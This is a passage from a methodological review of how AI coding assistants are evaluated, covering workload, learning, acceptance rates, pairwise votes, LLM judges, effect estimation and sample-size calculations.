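Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters when most answers are the same. Two graders who each tick 90% of the rules at random will agree 82% of the time, so 98% agreement would give a κ of only 0.89.

Another test of quality is whether someone can build on the code. In the second part of that study, participants extended their game without the agent. Those who had used the agent in the first part did about as well as the others, but they did worse once the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the first version. The adjustment is hard to interpret because the agent affected that accuracy. People who built an equally accurate first version without the agent were probably better programmers, so the adjusted comparison is no longer between similar groups.

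Code written with autocomplete contained more comments in both RealHumanEval and the study by Weber and colleagues. Some of those comments are probably requests to the model, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean better documentation.

### Workload

Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, which has six questions about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, success, effort and frustration. RealHumanEval's participants answered each on a scale from 1 to 20. The table shows the average answers to four of the questions.

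| Arm | Mental demand | Frustration | Success | Physical demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 12.1 | 9.6 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| CodeLlama-7b, autocomplete | 14.5 | 11.9 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| CodeLlama-34b, autocomplete | 10.9 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-3.5, autocomplete | 11.4 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 4.7 |
| CodeLlama-7b, chat | 11.8 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| CodeLlama-34b, chat | 12.9 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-3.5, chat | 12.1 | 10.1 | 9.3 | 4.9 |
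| GPT-4o, chat | 12.0 | 9.8 | 8.4 | 3.6 |

Mozannar and colleagues report no significance tests for these scores, but the physical demand scores in the last column give some idea of the noise. Everyone was typing at a computer, so physical demand should hardly depend on the model, yet the averages range from 3.6 to 6.8. This suggests that a gap of three points can arise from chance or from differences in how people use the scale. All the differences in mental demand between a model and no model are smaller than that.

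The largest difference was in frustration, which was 3.9 points higher with CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete than without a model. This is consistent with complaints that the model, which had no training in infilling, made irrelevant suggestions. Yet participants using it also reported the lowest mental demand of any group. Averaging the six answers into one score would hide this contrast. It would also require reversing the success scores, because a high score is good on that question and bad on the others.

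Questionnaires can also miss extra effort. White, Rose and colleagues (*Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, 2026) had 20 students read short Java programs, half of them with access to the chatbot Gemini. Every three to five seconds, a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated, and the student pressed a button as fast as possible. People react more slowly when their main task takes more of their attention. Students reacted 11.2% more slowly with the chatbot, but their answers to the NASA questionnaire did not change significantly.

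Typing could have delayed the button presses, so the researchers excluded the moments when students were typing. Reactions were also 6.9% slower during a quiz that followed, when nobody had the chatbot, so typing can't fully explain the delay. But the vibrations gave many measurements per task and the questionnaire gave only one, so the questionnaire may have failed to detect a real change because it had much less data.

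### Learning and understanding

An assistant can save people time but leave them knowing less about their tools or their own code. To measure learning, researchers have to make sure both groups see the same material. Shen and Tamkin set five tasks in an early version of their experiment, but people with AI got through more of them and so saw more concepts. The researchers then cut the number of tasks to two and limited the quiz to what those tasks covered.

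The final quiz had 14 questions on concepts, reading code and finding errors. It had none on writing code, because small syntax errors would have affected the scores. The AI group scored lower, and the gap was widest on finding errors. The control group had run into more errors during the tasks, and the researchers think they learned by having to fix them alone.

People in the AI group used the assistant in very different ways. Four who left all the coding to it averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then asked questions about that code averaged 86%. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that participants chose these approaches themselves, so the scores don't show that asking for explanations protects learning. More curious or more able people may ask more questions and also do better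 on quizzes. To find out whether the approach matters, researchers would have to assign it at random, for example by giving some people an assistant that only explains.

The size of an effect on learning can also depend on when the test takes place. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who did a programming exercise with AI and 26 who did it without. Those with AI scored higher on the exercise (0.89 against 0.69) but lower on a quiz about it (0.41 against 0.53). Immediately afterwards, 85% of the students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those who had used it. In this study, however, the gap in quiz scores was the same 48 hours later.

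Testing whether people understand their own program is harder, because everyone's program is different. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, a language model wrote questions about each participant's code, and people who had used the agent did much worse on them. To check that the questions didn't give away their answers, the researchers had two students answer some without seeing the code. The students got 38% right, worse than guessing. The questions may still have differed in difficulty, since some code is harder to remember.

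Oertel and colleagues had each participant write one short Java method alone and one with a chat model. They then planted four errors in each method for the participant to find, which avoided the need to write questions. Participants also looked for errors in a third program that they had never seen. The researchers did not mention the error search beforehand, because people who expect a test study their code more carefully than usual.

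| | Written alone | Written with the model | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Time to look for errors | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |

The model thus saved about ten minutes of writing, but it added half a minute of checking and led people to miss a few errors. For a single short method, that is worthwhile unless the missed errors are serious. The result could be quite different for a large program that people return to months later, which these experiments are too short to test.

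*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming students. On average, AI raised exam results by 0.14 standard deviations, but the confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.47, so the true average effect could be harmful or helpful. The results depended strongly on whether students could use AI in the exam. In three of the studies the AI group could, so those exams measured what students can do with AI and can't show whether they learned more.

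### Ratings of helpfulness

RealHumanEval's participants rated chat as significantly more helpful than autocomplete (p < 0.001), although people using the same model performed about equally well with either. GPT-4o's chat was rated 6.9 out of 10 and GPT-3.5's chat 6.3. CodeLlama-34b was rated 3.3, lower than CodeLlama-7b at 4.2, even though people using the larger model worked faster.

No participant in RealHumanEval tried both chat and autocomplete, so they had to judge their assistant against whatever they already knew. Weber and colleagues had every participant try both, and the two were rated about the same. Their chat assistant could also receive selected code and insert its answer with one click, which should have made it more convenient than RealHumanEval's. But the two studies also used different models, so comparing them doesn't show how much people's opinion of an assistant depends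 on the kind of assistance it gives.

People judge their own performance accurately in some studies and inaccurately in others. Shen and Tamkin's control group thought they had learned more than the AI group did, and they scored higher on the quiz. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, each extra point in people's ratings of their own understanding, on a five-point scale, went with about 20% less time per error found. But 18 of 33 people gave the same rating to the code they wrote alone and the code they produced with the model. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with AI did better on a test but did not think they knew more. Experienced open-source developers in a 2025 trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

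People may also have good reasons to like a tool that doesn't improve their performance. Users of the agent in *(Im)Paired Programming* said they understood their code less well, but they still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use. An employer may care about this preference too, but it is a different outcome from speed, and a study needs to ask about it separately.

A survey question can be worded so that no answer clearly reports harm. Someone who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that the tool made no difference or that it made them less productive. A scale from "much slower" to "much faster", with "no change" in the middle, would separate these two answers.

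### Comparing results across studies

In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers and industry reports on programmers who work with AI assistants. They found 187 different markers, their word for anything researchers use as a sign of productivity, from the number of commits to feelings of stress. A typical study used five.

Studies that seem to measure the same thing may not be comparable. Some researchers time tasks and report seconds, hours or percentages, while others ask people how much time they think they saved. Some measure a whole task and others only part of it. Wittig and colleagues conclude that readers can usually compare the direction of such results but not their size. In their sample, 71% of the results based on people's perceptions were positive, against 54.5% of those based on objective measures. The two kinds of result often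 come from different studies with different tools, so the gap may not be entirely due to people overrating AI.

Results converted to standard deviations share a scale but can still measure different things. Maier and colleagues converted the results of 14 productivity studies this way and found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations, with 0.73 in laboratory experiments and almost exactly zero in open-source projects. Nine of the studies measured the time to complete a task, four counted commits and one counted lines of code. Timing a set task is much easier in a laboratory than in a live project, so the choice of measure may explain some of the difference between the settings.

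A percentage gain in output can't be compared directly with a percentage reduction in time. Weber and colleagues write that their gain of about 65% in requirements matches the 56% that Peng and colleagues had found for Copilot, but the 56% is a reduction in time. Someone who needs 55.8% less time gets 1/0.442 = 2.26 times as much done per minute, a gain of 126%. If the 65% is also per minute, like Weber and colleagues' main measure of efficiency, it corresponds to only 39% less time per requirement.

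## Acceptance rates, copied code and votes as substitutes for performance

RealHumanEval's participants saw 5,204 autocomplete suggestions in total. In four weeks of early 2022, GitHub showed about 3.8 million suggestions to 2,047 programmers who were trying out Copilot, and recorded which ones they accepted. The programmers were doing their own work, and GitHub didn't have to write tasks, pay participants or ask anyone to work without AI.

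An acceptance rate is a proxy measure, an easily logged quantity that evaluators use in place of the outcome they care about. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) also lists how often programmers actively dismiss a suggestion, for example with the escape key, and the share of their code that comes from completions. For chat, the usual proxy is how often people copy code from the replies. These measures help in choosing between models only if the model with the better score also helps programmers more.

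### The evidence for acceptance rate

In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub (2022) compared Copilot's logs with its users' opinions of it. They emailed 17,420 users and asked how much they agreed with twelve statements, such as that Copilot helped them finish tasks faster or feel less frustrated. They averaged each person's answers into one productivity score. Of all the logged measures, acceptance rate had the highest correlation with this score, at 0.24. Accepted characters per hour had a correlation of 0.16, and the share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes had no correlation with the score.

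This surprised the researchers, who had expected code that stays in the file to be a better sign than code that someone merely accepts. Their explanation is that a rough draft can be more useful than a correct but obvious line, even if the programmer rewrites most of it.

A correlation of 0.24 is weak. Its square is about 0.06, so acceptance rate accounts for only about 6% of the variation in people's scores. Yet *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* cites the result as evidence that acceptance rate "strongly correlates" with perceived productivity.

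All of these people also used the same model. The correlation shows that users who accept more of Copilot's suggestions tend to think better of it, perhaps because they like the tool or because it suits their work. It doesn't show that a model with a higher acceptance rate would make the same people faster. Ziegler and colleagues point out that perceived productivity may differ from actual productivity.

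The rate also depends on who is programming. Among users in the United States, it was 21.2% in normal working hours and 23.5% at weekends, mostly because different people were programming. People who usually program only on weekdays accepted fewer suggestions when they did program on a weekend. Acceptance was also higher for JavaScript and Python than for TypeScript. If a company changes its model and many hobbyists join in the same month, the acceptance rate may rise by a percentage point or two even if the new model is no better. Randomly assigning users to the old or new model would avoid this problem.

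The developer of a code model can raise its acceptance rate artificially. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of cutting every suggestion in half and showing the second half after the programmer accepts the first. Suppose programmers accept 27 of 100 suggestions. After the change, they see 100 first halves and accept 27, then see 27 second halves and accept those too. The acceptance rate rises from 27% to 54/127 = 43%, although the programmers end up with the same code and press the tab key twice as often.

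Tool developers may cause a similar distortion without meaning to. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) uses 66,329 logged suggestions from a company to study which ones programmers accept. A tool that hid the suggestions it expected programmers to reject would have a higher acceptance rate, even if some of those suggestions would have been useful. According to *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024), earlier research found that optimising for acceptance leads to shorter and usually less useful suggestions. Ziegler and colleagues recommend acceptance rate for comparing small changes to one model, but warn that it is less valid when other features of the tool change too.

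### A faster model with a lower acceptance rate

RealHumanEval measured both acceptance and speed for several models, and the two measures ranked the CodeLlama models in opposite orders. Participants accepted 15% of GPT-3.5's suggestions, 9% of CodeLlama-7b's and 5% of CodeLlama-34b's. In the chat arms, they copied code from 35% of GPT-3.5's replies, 29% of CodeLlama-7b's and 27% of CodeLlama-34b's. But participants with CodeLlama-34b took about 74 seconds less per task than those with CodeLlama-7b, which saved no time.

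Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences don't necessarily match performance, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. The difference between the 5% and 9% acceptance rates could easily be chance (p = 0.19), and the differences in copying were not significant. Each autocomplete arm had about 1,700 suggestions, but these were shown to only 25 to 35 people, and people vary widely in how much they accept. The 74-second gain in speed pools the autocomplete and chat arms, so part of it comes from people who never saw an autocomplete suggestion. GPT-3.5 ranked first on both acceptance and speed, and the two rankings differed on only one of the three pairs of models.

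The researchers looked for explanations in participants' comments. Irrelevant autocomplete suggestions, probably due to the model's lack of infilling training, would explain CodeLlama-34b's low acceptance rate, but not why people using it were faster than those using CodeLlama-7b. One possible reason is that very bad suggestions, such as those that trail off into Korean, can be dismissed quickly.

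Suppose a model makes 100 suggestions. The programmer accepts 5, which save a minute each, and dismisses the other 95 in one second each, for a net saving of 300 − 95 = 205 seconds. A second model's 100 suggestions look more plausible, so the programmer accepts 9, which save 30 seconds each, and takes two seconds to reject each of the other 91. The net saving is 270 − 182 = 88 seconds. In this invented example, the second model has nearly twice the acceptance rate but saves less than half as much time.

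In chat, some participants may have copied nothing because they solved the problem from memory during the 10-second wait for CodeLlama-34b's reply. But copying differed by only two percentage points between the two CodeLlama models, so there is little to explain.

Counting copied code also misses much of the help that chat gives. Someone who learned about `cumsum()` from a reply and typed it in got the help they needed, but the log shows no copy. Acceptance rates can miss help from autocomplete in the same way. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* points out that a rejected suggestion may remind a programmer of the right function even though its arguments are wrong.

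### Requested and automatic suggestions

Participants in RealHumanEval were 3 to 10 times as likely to accept a suggestion they had requested with the hotkey as one that appeared automatically. Among requested suggestions, they seemed to prefer those from CodeLlama-34b to those from CodeLlama-7b, and they also worked faster with CodeLlama-34b.

A person who presses the hotkey wants code at that moment and will read it, while a person who pauses may be thinking about something else and will often reject even a good suggestion. The overall acceptance rate therefore depends on the timing of suggestions as well as their quality. The hotkey may also have helped CodeLlama-34b if participants used it mostly at the end of their code, where the model's suggestion did not have to fit any code that followed. Other researchers could check this in the published logs, which include the code after the cursor.

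However, participants decided when to request suggestions, and those whose model had been helpful may have done so more often and in harder situations. Comparing models only on requested suggestions is therefore not fully randomised, but it removes much of the noise from badly timed suggestions.

### What programmers do before and after accepting

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied what programmers do between logged events. Twenty-one programmers each did a task with Copilot, taking 12 minutes on average. Immediately afterwards, they watched a recording of their screen and labelled each stretch between two events with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code, waiting for a suggestion or checking one.

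Checking suggestions took up 22.4% of the time, more than any other activity, while writing new code took 14%. Activities that exist only because of Copilot, including waiting for suggestions and writing comments to prompt them, added up to 51.5%. The study had no group without Copilot, so these figures don't show how much time the tool saved or wasted. Much of the checking may have replaced typing or searching the web. An acceptance rate doesn't measure the time these activities take, and two models with the same rate could need very different amounts of checking.

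Programmers also often accepted a suggestion before deciding whether it was any good. Some wanted to see the code in the editor's usual colours instead of grey. Others received suggestions one line at a time and needed several lines to judge them. Suppose Copilot proposes the faulty `sum_product` from the first section line by line. The programmer accepts the line that sets both variables to 0, the loop header, and the two lines inside the loop. They then notice that the product will always be 0 and change one character, but the log still counts all four suggestions as accepted.

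The participants labelled 61 stretches as this kind of postponed checking. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. The time on screen before acceptance also understated how long they spent on postponed suggestions. It averaged 3.3 seconds, but the total including the later checking was 15.2 seconds.

Rejections can be just as misleading. Copilot showed participants 234 suggestions while they were writing comments to tell it what they wanted, and they accepted 10.7% of them. But 81% of these attempts at prompting ended with the programmer accepting a suggestion. The researchers suspect that participants wanted to word their prompts themselves and that the suggestions interrupted them.

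Individual acceptance rates in this small group ranged from 14% to 61%. Because people differ this much, a between-subjects comparison of two models needs many participants, even if each one sees many suggestions.

### Code that stays in the file

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues recommend counting the accepted suggestions that are still in the code after, for example, ten minutes. RealHumanEval checked accepted suggestions after 15, 30 and 60 seconds and counted those whose exact text was still in the file. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b stayed in the file more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the ranking of the models by how fast programmers worked with them.

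That is encouraging, but it rests on very few suggestions. If each arm received the same number of suggestions, participants accepted only about 90 from CodeLlama-34b. Survival rates can also be high for a poor model, because people who accept only its best suggestions will keep nearly all of them. If people accept two of a model's 100 suggestions and keep both, its survival rate is 100%.

Dividing the surviving suggestions by all those shown, instead of by those accepted, avoids the problem. Results from Ziegler and colleagues support this choice. The share of accepted suggestions that stayed unchanged for 30 seconds had a correlation of only 0.06 with perceived productivity. When they divided by all displayed suggestions instead, the correlation was 0.21, almost as high as for acceptance rate. Perceived productivity is the programmers' own opinion, so these correlations don't show whether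 either measure tracks speed.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as surviving. The average user in that study accepted 504 suggestions in four weeks. Ten minutes after being accepted, 241 of them (48%) were unchanged, and 382 (76%) were either unchanged or less than a third changed. The strict count excludes a suggestion even if the programmer only renamed a variable, while the looser one can include a suggestion that needed a one-character fix to a serious bug, as in `sum_product`.

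How long to wait before checking whether programmers have kept a suggestion depends on the work. After ten minutes, they may change a line because their plans have changed, not because the suggestion was bad. Tasks in RealHumanEval took six minutes on average, so a ten-minute wait would have been too long. In larger projects, a bug may not show up for weeks.

People may benefit from code they don't keep. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, surveyed 57 employees of a technology company. Many said they kept a quarter to half of the code their assistant generated, yet 88% thought the assistant made them more productive. Both figures are self-reported, so they don't measure time saved.

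### Votes between two completions

Comparing models by acceptance rate means comparing suggestions made at different moments, and often to different people. Copilot Arena avoids this by having users choose between two completions for the same place in the same file, accepting the upper one with tab or the lower one with shift and tab. Chi and colleagues collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users in three months, offering free access to good models instead of payment. By April 2025 they had more than 25,000 votes, and two developers had used the system to test models before release.

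To turn votes into a ranking, Chi and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β. The probability that model i beats model j is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

The probability that one model wins depends only on the gap between the two strengths. If they are equal, each model wins half the time. If one is 0.4 higher, it wins with a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.4) = 1/1.67, or about 60%. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, which compares two models fairly even if they are rarely paired with each other, as long as both have been paired with the others.

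The gap between the best of the ten models, DeepSeek Coder, and the worst, GPT-4o mini, was only 0.22, so the best would beat the worst in about 55% of votes. The top two models were 0.01 apart, so each would win about half the votes between them.

The ranking had little in common with rankings from static benchmarks. Chi and colleagues measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.10, −0.15 and −0.10 for three static benchmarks. It was 0.48 for Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers to their questions, and 0.62 for its ranking on coding questions alone.

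The researchers think this is because their users' work differs from benchmark problems. Only 18% of the code in Copilot Arena was about designing algorithms, the usual subject of benchmarks. Between votes on algorithms and votes on websites and server software, the chance of winning changed by more than 16.6 percentage points in 28 of 90 comparisons between models. Between Python and other languages, it changed that much in only 6. In RealHumanEval, the effect of a model also depended heavily on the kind of task.

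But ten models are too few to measure such correlations precisely. The approximate 95% confidence interval is about 0 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.62 and about −0.6 to 0.7 for the correlation of 0.10, so the true correlations could be equal. Some benchmarks also lacked scores for one or two models, and several models were so close in strength that a few hundred more votes could have reordered them.

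### What a vote after seven seconds can show

Half of the votes came within seven seconds of the completions appearing. In that time, a programmer can see whether a completion is in the right language, fits the surrounding code and does roughly what they had in mind, but they can't run it. If the two completions for `sum_product` differ only in whether the product starts at 0 or 1, many programmers will miss the mistake. Their votes then reflect which code looked better, not the time they later lose to the bug.

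Appearance has some measurable effect on votes. Chi and colleagues found that longer completions won more often, even after accounting for which model had produced them. Optimising for acceptance, by contrast, tends to favour shorter completions. A short suggestion is easier to check when people are deciding whether to accept it, but when they choose between two, the longer one may look like more work done. Neither tendency is strong evidence of which length saves time.

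Many voters may not have compared the two completions. Users chose the upper one 86% of the time, although the software put the models in random order. Chi and colleagues argue that this was not just a reflex, because people took a median of six seconds to choose the upper completion and nine to choose the lower. But they could have spent those six seconds reading only the upper one. When the two completions were similar, people who chose the lower one took longer, as expected if they were comparing them, but people who chose the upper one did not.

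Because the order was random, this habit doesn't favour any model, but it makes good and bad models look more alike. Suppose 72% of voters always take the upper completion and the other 28% choose on merit, which would give the upper one 72 + 14 = 86% of the votes. Among the 72%, every model wins half the time. If the best model beats the worst in 55.5% of all votes, its share p among the careful voters must satisfy

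$$0.72\times 0.5+0.28\,p=0.555$$

so p is about 70%. The difference between the models would then be much larger than the ranking suggests, and only about 3,200 of the 11,604 votes would contain any information about it. Real voters don't fall into two such neat groups, so this is only a rough indication.

A vote also requires someone to accept one of the completions. Chi and colleagues served more than 4.5 million suggestions, and nearly all of them led to no vote. A model that is often useless but occasionally very good could rank well, because most of the cases where it is useless lead to no vote.

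### Model judges in place of voters

Some evaluators replace human voters with a language model that judges which of two answers is better. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 such judges against developers' choices, using about 500 examples each of chat answers, edits to existing code, and completions from Copilot Arena. It included only completion pairs where the developer had chosen the lower one, because developers who chose the upper one may never have looked at the other.

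The best judges agreed with developers on 68% of completions, 67% of chat answers and 56% of edits, where guessing would give 50%. These figures exclude the many cases in which the judge changed its pick when the two answers swapped places. On 30 examples of each kind, the majority view of human annotators matched the developer's choice 83%, 70% and 67% of the time respectively, so the choices were partly predictable. All the judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

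To find out where the judges went wrong, the researchers listed criteria, such as clarity and error handling, and had a language model mark which answer in each pair did better on each. They then estimated how much weight developers and judges gave each criterion, and found significant differences on eight. In chat, judges favoured longer explanations of the code, while developers preferred shorter ones. For completions, judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code was logically correct, and less to whether it was explicit and clear.

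Mittal and colleagues count each of these differences as an error by the judge. That is right for predicting votes, but a judge that gives more weight to whether the code works might be more accurate about how much a model helps than a developer who had seven seconds to choose. Finding out would require a timed experiment with the same models that people vote on. Chi and colleagues did not compare their ranking with the results of any user study, because such studies are hard to keep up to date.

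## Estimating effects and choosing the sample size

In a timed experiment, researchers record who worked on each task, in which arm, and for how many seconds. They use these data to estimate how much the model helped, with a range that reflects the uncertainty. With too few participants, that range is too wide to distinguish a useful model from a useless one.

### A percentage change in time

The quantity that a study sets out to estimate is its estimand. For speed, a common choice is the percentage change in the average time per task, which *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* defines as

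$$S=\frac{\mathbb{E}[T\mid\text{AI}]}{\mathbb{E}[T\mid\text{no AI}]}-1$$

S is the percentage change in task time with AI, so −50% means that tasks take half as long and +100% means that they take twice as long. RealHumanEval's control group averaged 400 seconds per task, and people with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less, so S is −78/400 = −19.5%. Percentages are easier to compare across studies than seconds, because 78 seconds is a lot on a six-minute task and very little on a two-hour one.

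S compares two averages, so it can differ from the average of the percentage changes. Suppose AI cuts one task from 5 minutes to 2.5 and lengthens another from 60 minutes to 66. The changes are −50% and +10%, which average −20%. But the total time rises from 65 minutes to 68.5, so S is about +5%.

### Working with logarithms

Most tasks take a few minutes and a few take very long. Among 30 task times of about six minutes each, a single time of 30 minutes raises the average by 48 seconds. Researchers therefore often analyse the logarithm of the time, which gives extreme values less weight. It also suits percentage effects, because going from 5 minutes to 10 is the same distance on a log scale as going from 50 to 100. The usual model is

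$$\log T_i=a+b\,\text{AI}_i+c\,\log D_i+\varepsilon_i$$

T is the time for task i, AI is 1 if the programmer had the model and 0 otherwise, D is the difficulty of the task, and ε covers everything else that affects the time. A program finds the values of a, b and c that fit the data best. If two tasks are alike in D and ε, but only one is done with AI, their logarithms differ by b. The time with AI is then e^b times the time without it, and the estimated effect is

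$$S=e^{b}-1$$

If b is −0.20, the effect is e^−0.20 − 1 = −18%. For small effects b itself is close to the percentage, but a b of −0.80 means a saving of 55%, not 80%. The confidence interval converts the same way. With a standard error of 0.08, the interval for b runs from −0.357 to −0.043, so the interval for the effect runs from −30% to −4%.

Researchers have to estimate each task's difficulty, D, before random assignment, or the language model could influence the estimate. In the trial of open-source developers, D was the developer's own forecast of how long the task would take without AI. When all participants work from the same pool of tasks, as in RealHumanEval, researchers can instead give each task its own constant in the statistical model.

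The log method can be misleading when AI helps with some tasks and hinders others. For the two tasks above, it gives √(0.5 × 1.1) − 1 = −26%, although the total time went up. The formula for S is correct only if ε has the same distribution with and without AI, but here the times are more spread out with AI because it shortened the short task and lengthened the long one. An employer who pays by the hour cares about the total, so the plain ratio of average times is worth computing too. In the open-source trial, the two methods gave similar results.

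### Several tasks from the same person

RealHumanEval's participants completed 888 tasks, but there were only 243 participants. Someone who is slow on one task is usually slow on the next, so the 888 times contain less information than 888 times from different people would. If ρ is the share of the variation in times that comes from differences between people, and each person does m tasks, the effective number of observations is

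$$\frac{\text{number of tasks}}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 3.65 tasks per person and a ρ of 0.3, the 888 tasks provide about as much information as 495 independent ones. A regression that treated all 888 as independent would produce confidence intervals about a quarter too narrow.

The simplest remedy is to average each person's times and analyse one number per participant, as Mozannar and colleagues did. Another is to keep all the rows but compute clustered standard errors, which allow one person's errors to be related to each other. A mixed-effects model goes further and estimates the differences between people and between tasks:

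$$\log T_{ij}=a+b\,\text{AI}_i+u_i+v_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here u is how much slower or faster person i is than average, and v is how much harder or easier task j is than average. This model can handle participants who solved different tasks, whereas a plain average makes someone look slow for solving a hard one.

Clustering matters less when researchers randomise each task separately, because every developer then works both with and without AI. The open-source trial had only 16 developers, and its main analysis does not use clustering. According to the paper, clustering is appropriate if the developers are treated as a random sample of a larger group. The choice made little difference, although resampling both developers and tasks gave somewhat wider intervals.

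Mozannar and colleagues corrected for differences between the five task sets by z-scoring results within each set. Someone who took 450 seconds in a set with an average of 400 then gets the same score as someone who took 350 in a set with an average of 300, if both sets have the same spread. However, this gives the effect in standard deviations, which few readers can interpret. Adding a constant for each set to the regression makes much the same correction and keeps the result in seconds or percentages.

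### Many comparisons

By convention, researchers call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is that at least one will pass that test by luck. Comparing each of RealHumanEval's seven models with the control arm, on both time and tasks completed, takes 14 tests. If no model had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 51%. The tests share a control arm, so they are not independent and the actual chance would differ, but it would still be well above 5%.

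The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common one, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/14 = 0.0036. Mozannar and colleagues used the milder Benjamini–Hochberg method, which aims to keep false positives to at most 5% of the significant results on average. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th of m with a threshold of 0.05 × k/m. The last p-value at or below its threshold counts as significant, as do all those before it. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so three results are significant, compared with one under Bonferroni's threshold of 0.01.

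Researchers can also reduce the number of tests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing a single primary outcome before the experiment and treating the others as secondary.

Comparing two models' p-values doesn't show whether one helps programmers more than the other. In RealHumanEval, the estimated time saving was 78 seconds with GPT-3.5 (p = 0.04) and 64 seconds with CodeLlama-34b (p = 0.12). Only the first is significant at the 0.05 level, but the savings differ by just 14 seconds. With about 60 people per model, the standard error of that difference is about 28 seconds, so the study doesn't show that GPT-3.5 helps more.

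### How many participants

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. RealHumanEval had about 30 people per arm, and its times had a standard deviation of 153 seconds. The standard error of the difference between two arms is then

$$153\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{30}+\frac{1}{30}}\approx 39.5\text{ seconds}$$

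To be significant at the 5% level, the measured difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors, or 77 seconds. If the true difference were exactly 77 seconds, the measured one would fall short about half the time. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

$$(1.96+0.84)\times 39.5\approx 111\text{ seconds}$$

A single arm of RealHumanEval could reliably detect only a model that saved people at least about 112 seconds, or 28% of the control group's 400 seconds.

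Turning the formula around gives the number of people per arm needed to detect a difference δ, where σ is the standard deviation:

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

For a 10% (40-second) difference, n is about 230 people per arm. Eight arms would need about 1,840 people, more than seven times as many as took part. Because n is inversely proportional to δ², halving the difference quadruples the sample. If the 14-second gap between GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b were real, confirming it would take about 1,900 people per arm.

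These figures assume that 153 seconds is the standard deviation of participants' average times. If it is instead the standard deviation of individual task times, then with 3.6 tasks per person and a ρ of 0.3, the averages would have a standard deviation of about 108 seconds, and about 115 people per arm would be enough to detect a 10% difference. Researchers planning a new study should measure both standard deviations in a pilot.

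A study that is too small also tends to exaggerate the effects it finds. With 30 people per arm and a true saving of 40 seconds, only about one study in six would get a significant result, and each of those would report a saving of at least 77 seconds, nearly twice the true one. This exaggeration, known as the winner's curse, is one reason to be suspicious of a large effect from a small study. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that replications by other teams in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the original ones.

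### Measuring skill beforehand

The cheapest way to gain power is to measure something before the assignment that predicts how fast people will be, such as their time on an exercise without AI. A variable of this kind is a covariate. Including it in the regression removes the part of the variation that it explains. If it explains half the variance, researchers need only half as many people:

| True difference | People per arm, no covariate | People per arm, covariate explains half the variance |
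|---|---|---|
| 20% (80 seconds) | 58 | 29 |
| 10% (40 seconds) | 230 | 115 |
| 5% (20 seconds) | 919 | 460 |

With eight arms and a 10% difference to detect, a covariate that explains half the variance saves 920 people, or $13,800 at RealHumanEval's rate of $15 each. But the covariate would need a correlation of about 0.7 with the later times, which is a lot to expect from one short exercise. A correlation of 0.5 explains only a quarter of the variance, so the study would still need 173 people per arm.

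RealHumanEval's warm-up exercise could not provide a baseline measure of programming speed, because participants did it in the interface of their own arm. A good model may already have made them faster, so adjusting for warm-up speed could remove part of the effect the study was supposed to measure. A few minutes of work without AI before participants were assigned to arms would have avoided this.

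### Pooling, randomising tasks and fitting a line

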